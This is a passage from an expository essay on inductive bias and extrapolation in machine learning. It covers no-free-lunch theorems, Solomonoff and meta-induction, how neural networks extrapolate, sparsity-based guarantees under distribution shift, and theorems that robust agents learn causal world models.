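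Most people would guess 0, because $f_1(x)=x$ fits the observations. Ebtekar and colleagues offer a rival,

$$f_2(x) = (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) + x,$$

where one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 19. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so $f_2$ fits too, but $f_2(0)=9$. Since 19 is prime, the product is zero nowhere else, and the two functions disagree on all 16 of the other inputs. A nearest-neighbour model would predict 4, because 4 is the closest observed input. The count favours none of these answers. Similarity-based expectation is one more inductive bias, and it needs justifying as much as any rule does.

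If we multiply $f_2$ out and again keep only remainders, we get the cubic $x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$. It looks contrived, but counting candidate functions doesn't by itself explain why. In learning theory, a function from a small set of candidates is less likely to fit by luck than one from a large set, and there are 130,321 cubics of this kind (counting those whose leading coefficients are zero) but only 361 straight lines. However, $f_2$ also belongs to the set of functions $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$, which looks rigged even though it has 361 members, the same number as the set of lines. Preferring low-degree polynomials isn't a safe general rule either, because a straight line is a bad fit for some functions that are easy to describe, such as "round down to a multiple of ten".

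### Learning a bias from earlier problems

To answer the objection that straight lines have served us well before, Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same count to series of problems. There are $19^{19}$ functions from 19 inputs to 19 outputs, about two septillion, and we can number them. Suppose someone faces a series of problems and learns the whole correct function for each one before moving on to the next. The series is then itself a function, from the number of the problem to the number of its solution. After any number of solved problems, each possible solution to the next one appears in equally many of the series that fit the solutions so far. If the answer has been $f_1$ a hundred times in a row, counting supports $f_1$ no more than $f_2$ for the next problem.

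They apply this to evolution by imagining a population of creatures, each born to compute one function. Every day brings one input, and only creatures that return the correct number survive. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the population began with all functions in equal numbers, one creature in 6,859 survives these three days, and only one nineteenth of those survive the fourth, which is no better than chance. Selection helps on new inputs only if functions like $f_1$ were more common to begin with. Such functions probably would be more common in nature, because simple arrangements of molecules can compute simple functions, but then the bias existed before selection.

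This parallels Hume's argument that experience cannot support the uniformity principle without assuming it. A bias's past success counts in its favour only if the next problem will resemble the earlier ones, and assuming that it will is another bias, about problems instead of inputs. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) draws the same parallel and points out that someone also had to choose any procedure for deciding when a modelling framework is adequate.

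### Whether every function deserves equal weight

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. That conclusion depends on his choice to give every possible situation equal weight. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) endorse a 1995 objection by Bharat Rao and colleagues that giving all functions equal probability amounts to assuming that every unseen answer is random, whatever anyone has observed. Learning is impossible under that assumption, so the failure of every method is unsurprising.

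Equal weights are also not entirely neutral, because the result depends on what is weighted equally. Laplace treated every value of the *chance* of success as equally likely, so in his formula each success raises the probability of another. If we instead treat every *sequence* of successes and failures as equally likely, the probability of success stays at one half, whatever the past outcomes. In *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, Schurz (2023) calls the equal weighting of sequences hostile to induction.

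Wolpert replied that anyone who thinks some other weighting is correct has to show it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he never justified his own, and they seem right. A weaker result still holds without any weighting. Every method that takes only data does badly in some situation where another method does well.

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, strengthened this without using any weights. His learner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, predicts each digit before seeing it, and succeeds if it makes no mistakes after some point. If it makes none after the 500th digit, the first 500 digits and the learner's rule determine all the rest. Each sequence the learner masters therefore corresponds to a finite opening. Finite openings can be put in a numbered list, but Georg Cantor proved that endless sequences can't. So every learner fails on a larger infinity of sequences than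 it masters.

Belot also showed that there is no best learner. Every learner has an "evil twin", which always predicts the opposite digit and succeeds only on sequences where the original fails. Every learner can also be improved so that it succeeds on all the sequences it did before and on others too. These results also hold under a more lenient standard, where the learner may keep making mistakes as long as they become vanishingly rare. If two players take turns extending a sequence by as many digits as they like, the second can always make the learner fail even this standard.

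These results rule out a universal method, but they don't show that any particular bias is bad. A learner that fails on nearly every possible sequence might still succeed on all the sequences that occur in our world. Philosophers and computer scientists have given several answers to the separate question of what would justify believing that it does.

### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the demand for a justified algorithm is often misplaced. They note that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, which is their term for a set of candidate functions or a prior probability for each candidate. One such method picks the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Given the three observations, it returns $f_1$ if the user supplies the set of straight lines and $f_2$ if the user supplies the set of functions of the form $x^3-4x^2+a_1x+a_0$,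 so the bias lies in the user's choice of set.

Such a method can be good or bad relative to the set of candidates it is given. With enough training examples, a method that minimises errors on them will come close to the best candidate in the set, while one that *maximises* errors will come close to the worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that minimising errors has a justification that maximising them lacks, despite Wolpert's slogan. They reconcile this with the no-free-lunch theorems by noting that either method, once combined with a particular set, still has a bias and will fail in some situations.

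This defense of the methods succeeds, but it gives little support to extrapolation. The proofs assume that the training and test cases come from one distribution. The user must also choose the candidates and needs a reason for that choice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the reason will rest on earlier inductions, and those on others, which leads back to Hume's original problem.

Large neural networks make the difficulty worse. A big enough network can represent functions like $f_1$ and functions like $f_2$, so the set of candidates excludes almost nothing. The preference for one over the other comes from how training searches the set, and nobody stated it as an assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the line between method and model is hard to draw for deep learning. Their account works best for a statistician who chooses a small family of curves for stated reasons.

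### Local facts instead of general rules

John Norton, a philosopher of science, argued in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) that no general rules of induction exist. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, we may conclude that all bismuth does, but we may not conclude that all wax melts at 91 °C because a few samples do. The two arguments have the same form, but the first is good because of a fact about chemistry. Samples of an element generally have the same melting point, whereas "wax" names many different mixtures.

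On this view, the puzzle about $f(0)$ has no answer until someone specifies where the numbers come from. If they come from a machine that displays whatever number a person types in, the answer is 0. If a puzzle-setter generated them from a secret cubic, it may well be 9. Most people guess 0, perhaps because they have encountered the first case more often.

Norton's view also weakens one of Hume's premises. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe the philosopher Elliott Sober's argument that Hume confused the claim that every induction needs some assumption about the world with the claim that there is one assumption, such as the uniformity of nature, that every induction needs. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. If each inference relies on its own local fact, nobody has to defend a principle about nature as a whole.

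The local facts need support too. We know that elements have stable melting points because chemists measured many samples and generalised, relying on other facts to do so. Norton has replied that the facts in a mature science support one another, like the stones of an arch. But a chemistry written in grue-like terms, in which every law changes in 2040, could be just as coherent and would fit all the same measurements. Samir Okasha, another defender of local induction, thinks that an endless chain of modest assumptions is less troubling than one enormous, untestable assumption. He may be right, but that would not justify the assumptions in the chain.

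Norton's view implies, correctly it seems, that a network's inductive bias is not justified in general, but may be justified for a particular task if somebody knows a relevant fact about that task. For example, people who gave a network sines and cosines because they knew its target was periodic had grounds for trusting its predictions for the next cycle. Those grounds came from their knowledge of the target, so they would not carry over to the network's next task.

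### Simplicity as program length

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a completely general bias, which treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the data and gives more weight to shorter programs. Suppose someone feeds random bits to a universal computer, one that can run any program, and let $M(x)$ be the probability that its output starts with the sequence $x$. A given 20-bit program has a probability of $2^{-20}$ of coming up, about one in a million, and each further bit halves that probability. Solomonoff induction predicts that the next digit is 1 with probability $M(x1)/M(x)$, where $x1$ is $x$ followed by a 1.

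This comes with a guarantee, and the proof is short. Let $\nu$ be a predictor that some program of length $\ell$ computes, and let $\nu(x)$ be the probability it gives to the data. Since $M$ is a weighted mixture that includes $\nu$ with a weight of at least $2^{-\ell}$,

$$M(x) \ge 2^{-\ell}\,\nu(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log_2\frac{1}{M(x)} - \log_2\frac{1}{\nu(x)} \le \ell.$$

The logarithms measure each predictor's total loss in bits. A predictor that gave a probability of 1/2 to what happened loses one bit, and one that gave it a probability of 1/1024 loses ten. So Solomonoff's method loses at most $\ell$ bits more than $\nu$, however long the sequence is and wherever it comes from. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) write that this arguably solves the problem of formalising optimal induction.

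However, a program's length depends on the programming language. A translator between two languages has a fixed length, so changing the language changes any program's length by at most that amount. With enough data the difference often stops mattering, but it can still matter for extrapolation. A program that predicts green emeralds and one that predicts grue emeralds fit every observation before 2040 equally well, so no amount of data from before then changes the ratio of their weights. If the switch in 2040 makes the grue program 30 bits longer, the green program starts with about a billion times the weight and keeps that advantage until 2040. In a language with "grue" and "bleen" as basic terms, the grue program has the same advantage. Ebtekar and colleagues themselves note that one can describe any prior as a preference for simplicity in some language.

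Their proposal for 2026 is to stop looking for an absolute notion of simplicity. They measure length from an "information vantage point", which is everything the predictor already has access to. The text of *Hamlet* takes many thousands of characters to write out, but someone with an internet connection can produce it with a one-line command, and someone who knows it by heart needs only the title. In their version, the random programs can consult a store $q$ of all the available information. Let $M^q$ be the resulting predictor and $\mu_p$ any rival with code $p$. They prove that, up to a constant,

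$$\mathrm{loss}(M^q) - \mathrm{loss}(\mu_p) \le MI^q(p:x),$$

where $MI^q(p:x)$ is the number of bits that $p$ reveals about the data $x$ beyond what $q$ already reveals. A rival can win by a large margin only if its code already contains much of the answer, as it would if it included next year's football results. They also prove that no short program can be expected to create much information of this sort.

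This explains why $f_2$ seems like cheating. It's easy to write a program that settles on $f_1$ given only $f(4)=4$. To write one that picks $f_2$ before it has all three observations, we would have to build in about as much information as the observations contain.

But Ebtekar and colleagues claim only that no realistic alternative is much better than $M^q$, not that $M^q$ will predict well. Someone who grew up in a culture that uses "grue" has a different vantage point, from which blue emeralds in 2041 are the simple prediction. The theorem applies equally to that person and to us. It limits our losses and theirs, but is no reason for either of us to think the other is wrong.

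Solomonoff's method also can't be carried out by any computer, because no program can work out in general which other programs will ever produce output. Any predictor that a computer can run has an opposite, like Belot's evil twin, that takes about as long to run and may outperform it by an unlimited margin. Defenders of the method could answer the worry about languages by saying that different versions agree in the long run, but Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that computable approximations don't always agree even then. So a network that approximates Solomonoff induction doesn't inherit its guarantee.

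### Betting on the best method so far

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz also gives up on showing that induction is reliable. In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), he argues that a strategy he calls meta-induction is optimal, in that it predicts at least as well in the long run as any accessible method (one whose predictions and past record the user can look up). The strategy averages the predictions of all accessible methods, giving more weight to those that have done better so far.

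Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, set out the details. Predictions are numbers between 0 and 1, and each round a method scores between 0 and 1 for accuracy. If there are $m$ methods and method $i$ has a total score of $a_i$ after $n$ rounds, its weight is

$$w_i = e^{\eta a_i}, \qquad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{8\ln m}{n+1}}.$$

Suppose that after ten rounds one method has scored 8 and the only other has scored 5. The better one gets about 89% of the weight. If it now predicts 1 and the other predicts 0, meta-induction predicts 0.89. Whatever happens in the world, the strategy's average score after $n$ rounds falls short of the best method's by at most

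$$1.78\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}.$$

With ten methods, that is 0.085 after 1,000 rounds and 0.027 after 10,000. The proof doesn't assume that the future resembles the past, so it isn't circular. Schurz then adds the empirical claim that scientific induction has so far had a better record than rivals such as clairvoyance, so anyone following the strategy should favour induction for now.

Tom Sterkenburg concludes in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* (2019) that Schurz comes remarkably close to a justification of induction. In a companion paper on the pool of strategies, Sterkenburg (2019) objects that people keep inventing new methods, so Schurz needs a kind of optimality that still holds when the pool grows. Belot's results make this challenge more pressing, because for any computable predictor built by combining the methods in the pool, there is a better computable one outside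 it. Schurz replies that nobody can be blamed for not using a method they had no access to. This is reasonable, but it again concerns what we can be blamed for and not what will happen.

Spelda and Stritecky apply Schurz's idea to developers, who have to assume that the data a model receives in deployment will resemble the data they tested it on. They argue that nobody can show this assumption to be reliable without circular reasoning, and that developers should instead choose among training methods by how well each has performed when the setting changed in the past.

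This advice is sensible where records exist, but the bound covers averages over many rounds with feedback after each. With ten methods and ten rounds the bound is 0.85, which is almost no guarantee. It also offers little for the first prediction under new conditions, as the grue example shows. Up to 2040, a method that predicts green and a method that predicts grue have identical records and therefore equal weights. If 0 stands for green and 1 for blue, meta-induction will predict 0.5 for the first emerald after the change. Its predictions will improve quickly after that, but this doesn't help a model that gets only one attempt or gets no feedback.

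### What networks do by default

None of these accounts establishes which bias a real network has. Finding out takes experiments and mathematical analysis, and the answer depends on the kind of network and on how the new inputs differ from the training inputs.

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network that combines finitely many of these units using only weighted sums computes a function made of finitely many flat pieces, so along any straight path of inputs, the output eventually follows a straight line. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), Keyulu Xu and colleagues proved a sharper result for very wide two-layer networks, in which the difference between the output's slope and its final value shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ at distance $t$ from the origin. They also found that the outputs of trained networks usually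 became nearly straight soon after the inputs left the training range.

A ReLU network can extrapolate by more than similarity to past cases. If it learns to double numbers between −1 and 1 and continues with the same slope, it predicts 200 for the input 100, whereas copying the nearest training case would give 2. If it instead learns to *square* numbers between −1 and 1 and keeps the slope that the curve has at the edge, it predicts 199 for the same input, but the right answer is 10,000. In both cases, the ReLU units make the output a straight line outside the training range, and the data determine only its slope. The network follows a rule in the sense that it performs the same operation at any distance, but the examples didn't show that the rule was correct. Its prediction is justified only if there are other grounds for expecting a straight line.

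Katie Kang and colleagues found a different default in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023). As images or texts became less like the training data, many networks' outputs drifted towards a constant, often close to the best single answer one could give without seeing the input. For a network trained on 70% dogs and 30% cats, that answer is "70% dog". Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the network's internal features, which become weaker on unfamiliar inputs, so that fixed terms in the last layers determine more of the output. This needn't conflict with Xu's result, because multiplying an input by a hundred strengthens a ReLU network's response, while blurring a photograph removes the patterns the network responds to.

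A model that drifts to a constant prediction does not go beyond similarity to past cases. The formula for Hume's custom would give the same result if the new case were equally unlike all the past ones, since each outcome would then count in proportion to how often it had occurred. The constant is a good guess if dogs and cats occur in the same proportions in the new setting as in the old. Otherwise it is mainly useful as a warning, and Kang and colleagues used it to help a system decide when to act cautiously.

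A preference for simple functions is the most promising of the three, because it could lead a network to a rule that fits the data and holds elsewhere. Chris Mingard and colleagues studied it in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), using functions that take seven binary digits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs and so $2^{128}$ functions. If networks with random weights had no preference, each function would turn up with a probability of $2^{-128}$. Simple functions, meaning those whose list of outputs can be compressed, turned up vastly more often. The preference was strong enough to offset the far greater number of complex functions. When Mingard and colleagues set up the random weights to weaken the preference, networks generalised worse on simple targets.

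Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that this sort of bias explains much of what has puzzled people about deep learning. A model that can represent almost any function can still favour the simpler ones that fit the data. He showed that even a high-degree polynomial behaves this way if training penalises the higher powers more. But the guarantees he relies on apply to test cases drawn from the training distribution, so they don't cover inputs far from the training data.

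A preference for simplicity is also hard to distinguish from reliance on similarity. For example, one simple function copies the first of the seven digits. Each input has seven neighbours that differ from it in one digit, and six of them have the same output, so a nearest-neighbour model would also do well, and a network's success on this function shows little. A better test is parity, which is 1 when the number of 1s is odd. Parity takes one line of code, but all seven neighbours of every input have the opposite output, so a network that got it right on unseen inputs would be using more than closeness in the raw digits.

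Ebtekar and colleagues accept that networks favour simple functions and that real data are often simple, but they ask, "low complexity relative to what, and why?" Mingard's measure uses one way of listing the inputs and one method of compression, and the network's bias depends on its architecture and starting weights. This bias has suited data from many fields, which is good evidence for anyone who already trusts induction. It gives much weaker grounds for relying on the network when the inputs come from an unfamiliar process, because a simple function that fits the old data may use a feature, such as the colour of a stain, that means something else in the new data.

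## When extrapolation can be guaranteed: shared features and causal structure

A guarantee for a learned model is a theorem that if the training and test data are related in a certain way, the model's test error will probably be low. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that every such guarantee needs a condition, so the main question about each one is how much it assumes. The oldest assumes that the training and test cases come from the same distribution.

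### When training and test data match

Suppose a learner has a list of $|H|$ candidate functions, one of which is correct, and picks any candidate that makes no mistakes on $m$ random training examples. Call a candidate bad if its error is more than $\epsilon$.

1. A bad candidate gets one random example right with a probability below $1-\epsilon$, so it gets all $m$ right with a probability below $(1-\epsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\epsilon m}$.
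2. The probability that at least one bad candidate survives is therefore below $|H|e^{-\epsilon m}$.
3. This is at most $\delta$ once $m \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}$.

With a million candidates, 369 examples are enough to be 99% sure that the chosen function has an error of at most 5%. A billion candidates would require only about 138 more.

Many useful sets of candidates are infinite, so in 1989 Anselm Blumer and colleagues replaced the count with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane into two classes, it is 3, because lines can split three points (not in a row) in all eight ways but can't split any set of four points in all sixteen. If the VC dimension is $d$, the number of examples needed is roughly $d/\epsilon$ times a logarithmic factor.

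The proof works because a function that often errs on test cases would also have erred in training. Aaronson and colleagues show that a weaker link between the training and test distributions is enough. If the weight ratio is $\rho$, a function with a test error of $\epsilon$ has a training error of at least $\rho\epsilon$, and the proof still holds with $\rho\epsilon$ in place of $\epsilon$. A ratio of 0.002, as for the night-time photographs, requires at least 500 times as many examples. The theorem guarantees nothing if the ratio is zero, however large the training set.

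### A bound for two distributions

Shai Ben-David and colleagues took a different approach in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). Their bound adds two terms to the training error of a function $h$:

$$\mathrm{err}_{D'}(h) \le \mathrm{err}_{D}(h) + \sup_{g,g'\in H}\Big|\Pr_{D'}[g\neq g'] - \Pr_{D}[g\neq g']\Big| + \lambda$$

The middle term, the discrepancy, is the largest change from training to testing in how often any two candidates disagree. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total error on the two distributions that a single candidate can achieve. Let $f^*$ be that candidate. The rate at which $h$ disagrees with $f^*$ can rise by at most the discrepancy from training to testing, and any further increase in the error of $h$ comes from the mistakes of $f^*$.

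A developer can estimate the discrepancy from unlabelled inputs, but it is often too large to be useful. In the red-pixel example, the function that reports the animal and the one that also depends on the pixel agree on every training photograph but disagree on every photograph with a yellow corner. The discrepancy is therefore 1, and the model could be wrong every time without violating the bound. Aaronson and colleagues write that the condition for a useful bound seems almost never to hold in the cases that matter in practice. The bound is so loose because it is based on the worst pair of candidate functions, even if no sensible learner would choose either.

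The other term, $\lambda$, is harder to estimate because doing so requires labelled test cases. If the relation between inputs and labels has changed, there may be no candidate that does well on both distributions, and $\lambda$ would then be large.

### Functions that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues get a more useful guarantee by assuming that the truth is sparse, meaning that it depends on only a few features of the input. Let each input have $n$ features, and suppose that the true function $f$ uses at most $k$ of them. The learner considers only candidates that also use at most $k$. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the candidates for any fixed choice of $k$ features. Then, for some constant $C$, it is enough to have

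$$m \ge C\,\frac{d + k\log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate $h$ that fits them all has an error of at most $\epsilon$ on any test distribution that meets one condition. The features that $f$ or $h$ uses must have the same joint distribution as in training. All the other features can change in any way whatsoever.

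The proof is short. Whether $f$ and $h$ disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. Those features have the same distribution in testing as in training, so $f$ and $h$ disagree equally often in both, and the classic theorem limits how often they disagree in training. The term $k\log n$ is there because the learner doesn't know in advance which features matter. It grows slowly with the number of features, only doubling when that number goes from a thousand to a million.

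The condition has to include the features that $h$ uses, as their smallest example shows. Let the truth be $f(x)=x_1$, and let $x_2$ be 0 in every training example. The function $x_1 \oplus x_2$ (XOR) is 1 when exactly one of the features is 1. When $x_2$ is 0, this function equals $x_1$, so it fits the training data perfectly. If $x_2$ is 1 in every test example, the function is always wrong, although $x_1$ has the same distribution as before. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because $h$ uses $x_2$, whose distribution has changed. A learner limited to one feature could not have picked this function, but a learner allowed two could have. Nothing in the theorem favors $x_1$, so that learner would also need to prefer functions that use as few features as possible.

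Even that preference doesn't help when two features always occur together. Suppose half the training photographs show cats, all indoors, and half show dogs, all outdoors. A rule based on ear shape and a rule based on the background both fit the training data, and each uses one feature. In a new set of photographs, half the cats are outdoors and half the dogs are indoors. Each feature alone has the same distribution as in training, but their *joint* distribution has changed, and the background rule is now wrong half the time. The theorem doesn't cover this case, and the training data provide no reason to prefer the ear rule.

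### Sparsity and grue

Aaronson and colleagues apply the same idea to grue. Each stone has two features, the time $t$ and a number $e$ that is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The task is to predict 1 for a green stone and 0 for a blue one. Two functions fit everything seen before the switch date. One is $e$ at all times, and the other is $e$ before the date and $1-e$ afterwards. The first uses only $e$ and the second also uses $t$, so a learner limited to one feature must choose the first. If the true function is also $e$, the guarantee extends to stones examined after the date, even though the training examples all came before it, because neither the learned function nor the true one uses the time.

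But the result depends on the vocabulary, as Goodman's argument suggests. If the records are labeled "grue" and "bleen" instead of "green" and "blue", those from before the switch date look the same, and a learner limited to one feature will predict that emeralds are blue after that date. The theorem is still true, because if emeralds stay green, the correct function in this vocabulary uses two features, and the theorem assumes it uses only one.

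Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge the dependence, since their account starts from the claim that the world comes to us through distinguished features, such as those of sight and hearing. This claim has some merit, because a camera can detect green without tracking the date, whereas a device that reported "grue" would need a clock. That gives a creature with eyes, or a machine with a camera, a reason to treat green as basic, but it gives no reason to expect that emeralds will continue to be green.

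They also prove a version that depends less on the choice of features. In this version, $f$ and $h$ may each depend on a few weighted sums of the features, and the condition applies to the sums that either uses. This suits neural networks, whose first layer usually mixes all the inputs. But the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to $n$ instead of its logarithm, and they show that this is unavoidable for some simple sets of candidates. So a learner that has to find its own combinations may need far more data than one whose designer has listed the right features. Weighted sums don't solve the problem of grue either, because "grue" is not a weighted sum of colour and time.

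An experiment with census data gives a rough idea of how sparsity works in practice. Aaronson and colleagues trained models on 81,451 Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on 58,797 Texans. The models could use up to 711 columns of data, and a penalty on the weights controlled how many they did use. (The scores below average the accuracy on people above and below the threshold.)

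| Columns used (average) | Score on new Californians | Score on Texans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

A developer who looked only at the Californian scores would have seen almost no difference between the models using 102 and 702 columns. But the number of columns can't explain the whole fall in the Texan score, which dropped from 82.9% to 77.3% between two models even though the number of columns rose only from about 672 to 702. Relaxing the penalty also lets the weights grow, which may have caused some of the fall. Aaronson and colleagues claim only an association, since they couldn't check whether the theorem's condition held.

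### Whether this is similarity again

The sparsity theorem justifies relying on a model by similarity in the relevant respects, since it requires the test cases to have the same distribution as the training cases on the features that matter. With enough examples, a nearest-neighbour model that measured distance only on those features would often do well too. The theorem allows a model to ignore irrelevant differences, however large, but it doesn't support going beyond the training data on a feature that matters. Kepler's law works for planets far from their stars, but the theorem doesn't justify applying a model trained only on close planets to distant ones, because the period depends on distance from the star.

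The theorem applies to any function that fits the data and uses few features, whether it is a formula or a table, so it doesn't show that the model *computes* its answers by similarity. It improves on Hume's advice to expect similar effects from similar causes, because it specifies which similarities are enough. But it doesn't determine whether ears or backgrounds are relevant when both have fitted the data so far. Many researchers think that this choice requires knowledge of causes.

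### Interventions and stable mechanisms

Suppose it rains on 30% of mornings in some town. The ground is wet on 90% of rainy mornings and on 10% of other mornings, when someone has used a hose. The ground is therefore wet on 34% of mornings, and if you see wet ground, the probability that it has rained is 0.27/0.34, or about 79%. But if you wet the ground yourself, the probability of rain remains 30%.

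The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes $P(\text{rain} \mid \text{wet})$ for the first probability and $P(\text{rain} \mid do(\text{wet}))$ for the second. The *do* marks an intervention, which sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. *Causality and Scientific Inquiry* (2026) points out that $do(A=a)$ is not an event in the original probability space. A complete record of mornings when nobody intervened therefore contains no cases of it.

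A causal model answers both kinds of question. In the version called a causal Bayesian network, each variable has its own mechanism, which gives its probabilities for each state of its direct causes (its parents, $pa_i$). The probability of any full set of values is the product of these:

$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n) = \prod_i P(v_i \mid pa_i)$$

To calculate the effect of an intervention, one removes the factor for the variable that was set and keeps the others unchanged. This assumes that the intervention doesn't alter the other factors, an assumption that *Causality in the human niche* (2025) calls modularity. Its example is that turning on a hose wets the ground but doesn't change how rain wets it.

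Modularity explains why a causal relation may stay fixed while a correlation changes. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, the ground is still wet on 90% of rainy mornings if rain and hoses work as before. But the probability that wet ground indicates rain falls from 79% to about 16%. Only the figure for predicting wetness from rain carries over, because the move changed nothing except how often it rains. If the desert ground were sand that dried within minutes, the 90% figure would change too. Knowing the direction of cause and effect is therefore useful only if we also know which mechanisms the move has altered.

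A feature can be stable without being causal. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, claims to prove that a learner needs causal structure for any out-of-distribution guarantee. One step of the proof assumes that a feature whose relation to the outcome never changed would be "invariant and hence causal". But a barometer falls before storms in every town that has one, without causing them. A model that relied on barometers would do well in all these towns without using a cause of the weather.

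### Searching for what stays the same

Martin Arjovsky and colleagues tried to turn stability into a training method in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). The method uses training data from several settings and looks for a representation of the inputs for which the same predictor is the best possible in every setting. If 90% of cat photos on one website are taken indoors and 80% on another, the best prediction from the background differs between the two, so the method should discard the background. In its best-known test, they coloured handwritten digits so that colour predicted the label well in training and predicted the opposite label in testing. Ordinary training scored about 17% on the test and the new method scored about 67%. The shape of the digits allowed at most 75%.

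The method proved less reliable than this result suggested. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of its inventors, compared it with many others on seven collections of images. Carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as any of them. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski showed that even in a simple linear case the method can fail unless there are more training settings than misleading features. They also showed that in the nonlinear case it can fail badly unless the test data are similar to the training data, which is the limitation it was meant to overcome.

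### What a robust agent must have learned

A learner may still need to know causes even though one method for finding them failed. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what must be true of an agent that already copes with change. An agent here is anything that makes decisions, including a program that labels photographs. An agent's regret in a given setting is the best achievable average score minus its own.

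They proved that if an agent's regret stays below a bound $\delta$ under a large set of shifts, then its decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences its score. For small $\delta$, the errors in the model's probabilities are at most proportional to $\delta$. If the agent is optimal, the model is exact. They also proved the converse, that anyone with a good causal model can work out decisions with low regret. The main result has several assumptions:

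- The world has a causal structure with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no common cause is missing from the list.
- The agent's decisions don't affect the variables that its score depends on. A label doesn't change the photograph, but a robot's movements do change its surroundings, so the theorem excludes robots.
- The best decision depends on how the world is. If one decision were always best, the agent would need to know nothing.
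- The agent copes with all "local" interventions (setting a variable to a value, shifting it or flipping it, regardless of the other variables) on every relevant variable, including those it can't observe, and with all random mixtures of these.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred, and whoever reconstructs the model knows how the agent's score depends on its decision and on the world.
- The world is not one of a set of finely balanced exceptions, in which a variable affects the outcome without ever affecting the average score.

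The theorem covers agents that are told about the shift because their task is easier. An agent that must notice the shift itself needs at least the same knowledge.

### Reading a causal model off a choice of shoes

The proof shows how to reconstruct the causal model from the agent's decisions alone. For example, in the town where it rains on 30% of days, a walker must choose boots or shoes before she looks outside. She scores 1 for boots on wet ground or shoes on dry ground, and 0 otherwise. We know the scoring rule and what she chooses under each shift, but nothing about the weather.

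1. We tell her that someone has made it rain. She picks boots, so wet ground must be more likely than dry.
2. We tell her that someone has made it rain but has kept the ground dry with a cover. She picks shoes.
3. We tell her that the first of these happens with probability $q$, and otherwise the second. If rain wets the ground with probability $p$, boots are better by $2p-1$ on average in the first case and worse by 1 in the second. The two choices are equally good when $q(2p-1) = 1-q$, which gives $q = 1/(2p)$. As we raise $q$, she changes from shoes to boots at about 0.556, so $p$ is 0.9.
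4. We repeat this with the rain prevented, mixing in days when someone has wetted the ground. This gives a probability of 0.1 for wet ground without rain. As 0.9 and 0.1 differ, rain must influence the ground.
5. With no interference, the same method gives a probability of 0.34 for wet ground. Only one frequency of rain is consistent with all these numbers, and it is 30%.

The last step may be surprising, because her footwear reveals how often it rains even though rain affects her score only through the ground. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* describes the general pattern. To control the outcome under every disturbance, the agent must account for the direct causes of its score, then the causes of those causes, and so on.

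A walker who is only nearly optimal may change her footwear slightly too early or too late. With a regret of up to 0.05, her choices would put $p$ between about 0.86 and 0.95. That is accurate enough to show that rain wets the ground, but a cause that raised the probability from 0.50 to 0.52 could go unnoticed. Richens and Everitt tested a version of the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated worlds with two hidden variables to see how errors in the reconstructed model depended on the regret.

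### Later versions of the theorem

The most restrictive assumption was that the agent's decisions don't affect its surroundings. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, so their result covers cases like a robot that moves around a factory and uses tools. They also found conditions under which one robust agent's decisions are enough to work out the best decisions for other agents in the same environment.

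Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaced new settings with new goals. Their agent can see the full state of an unchanging environment, and it must achieve goals that consist of up to $n$ steps. Suppose that we ask it to try a lever $n$ times and let it commit beforehand to one of two outcomes, either that a door opens at most $k$ times or that it opens more than $k$ times. The value of $k$ at which it changes its commitment reveals roughly how likely the lever is to open the door. If the agent's chance of success on every goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, the error in a recovered probability $P$ is at most

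$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of 101 steps, this is about 0.075. An agent that pursues only immediate results may not have learned any of these probabilities, because it can choose the best action without knowing how likely that action is to work. They also found that coping with new settings requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. If two variables always change together from one moment to the next, an agent can plan well without knowing which of them influences the other. It needs to know this once something outside the system sets one of them.

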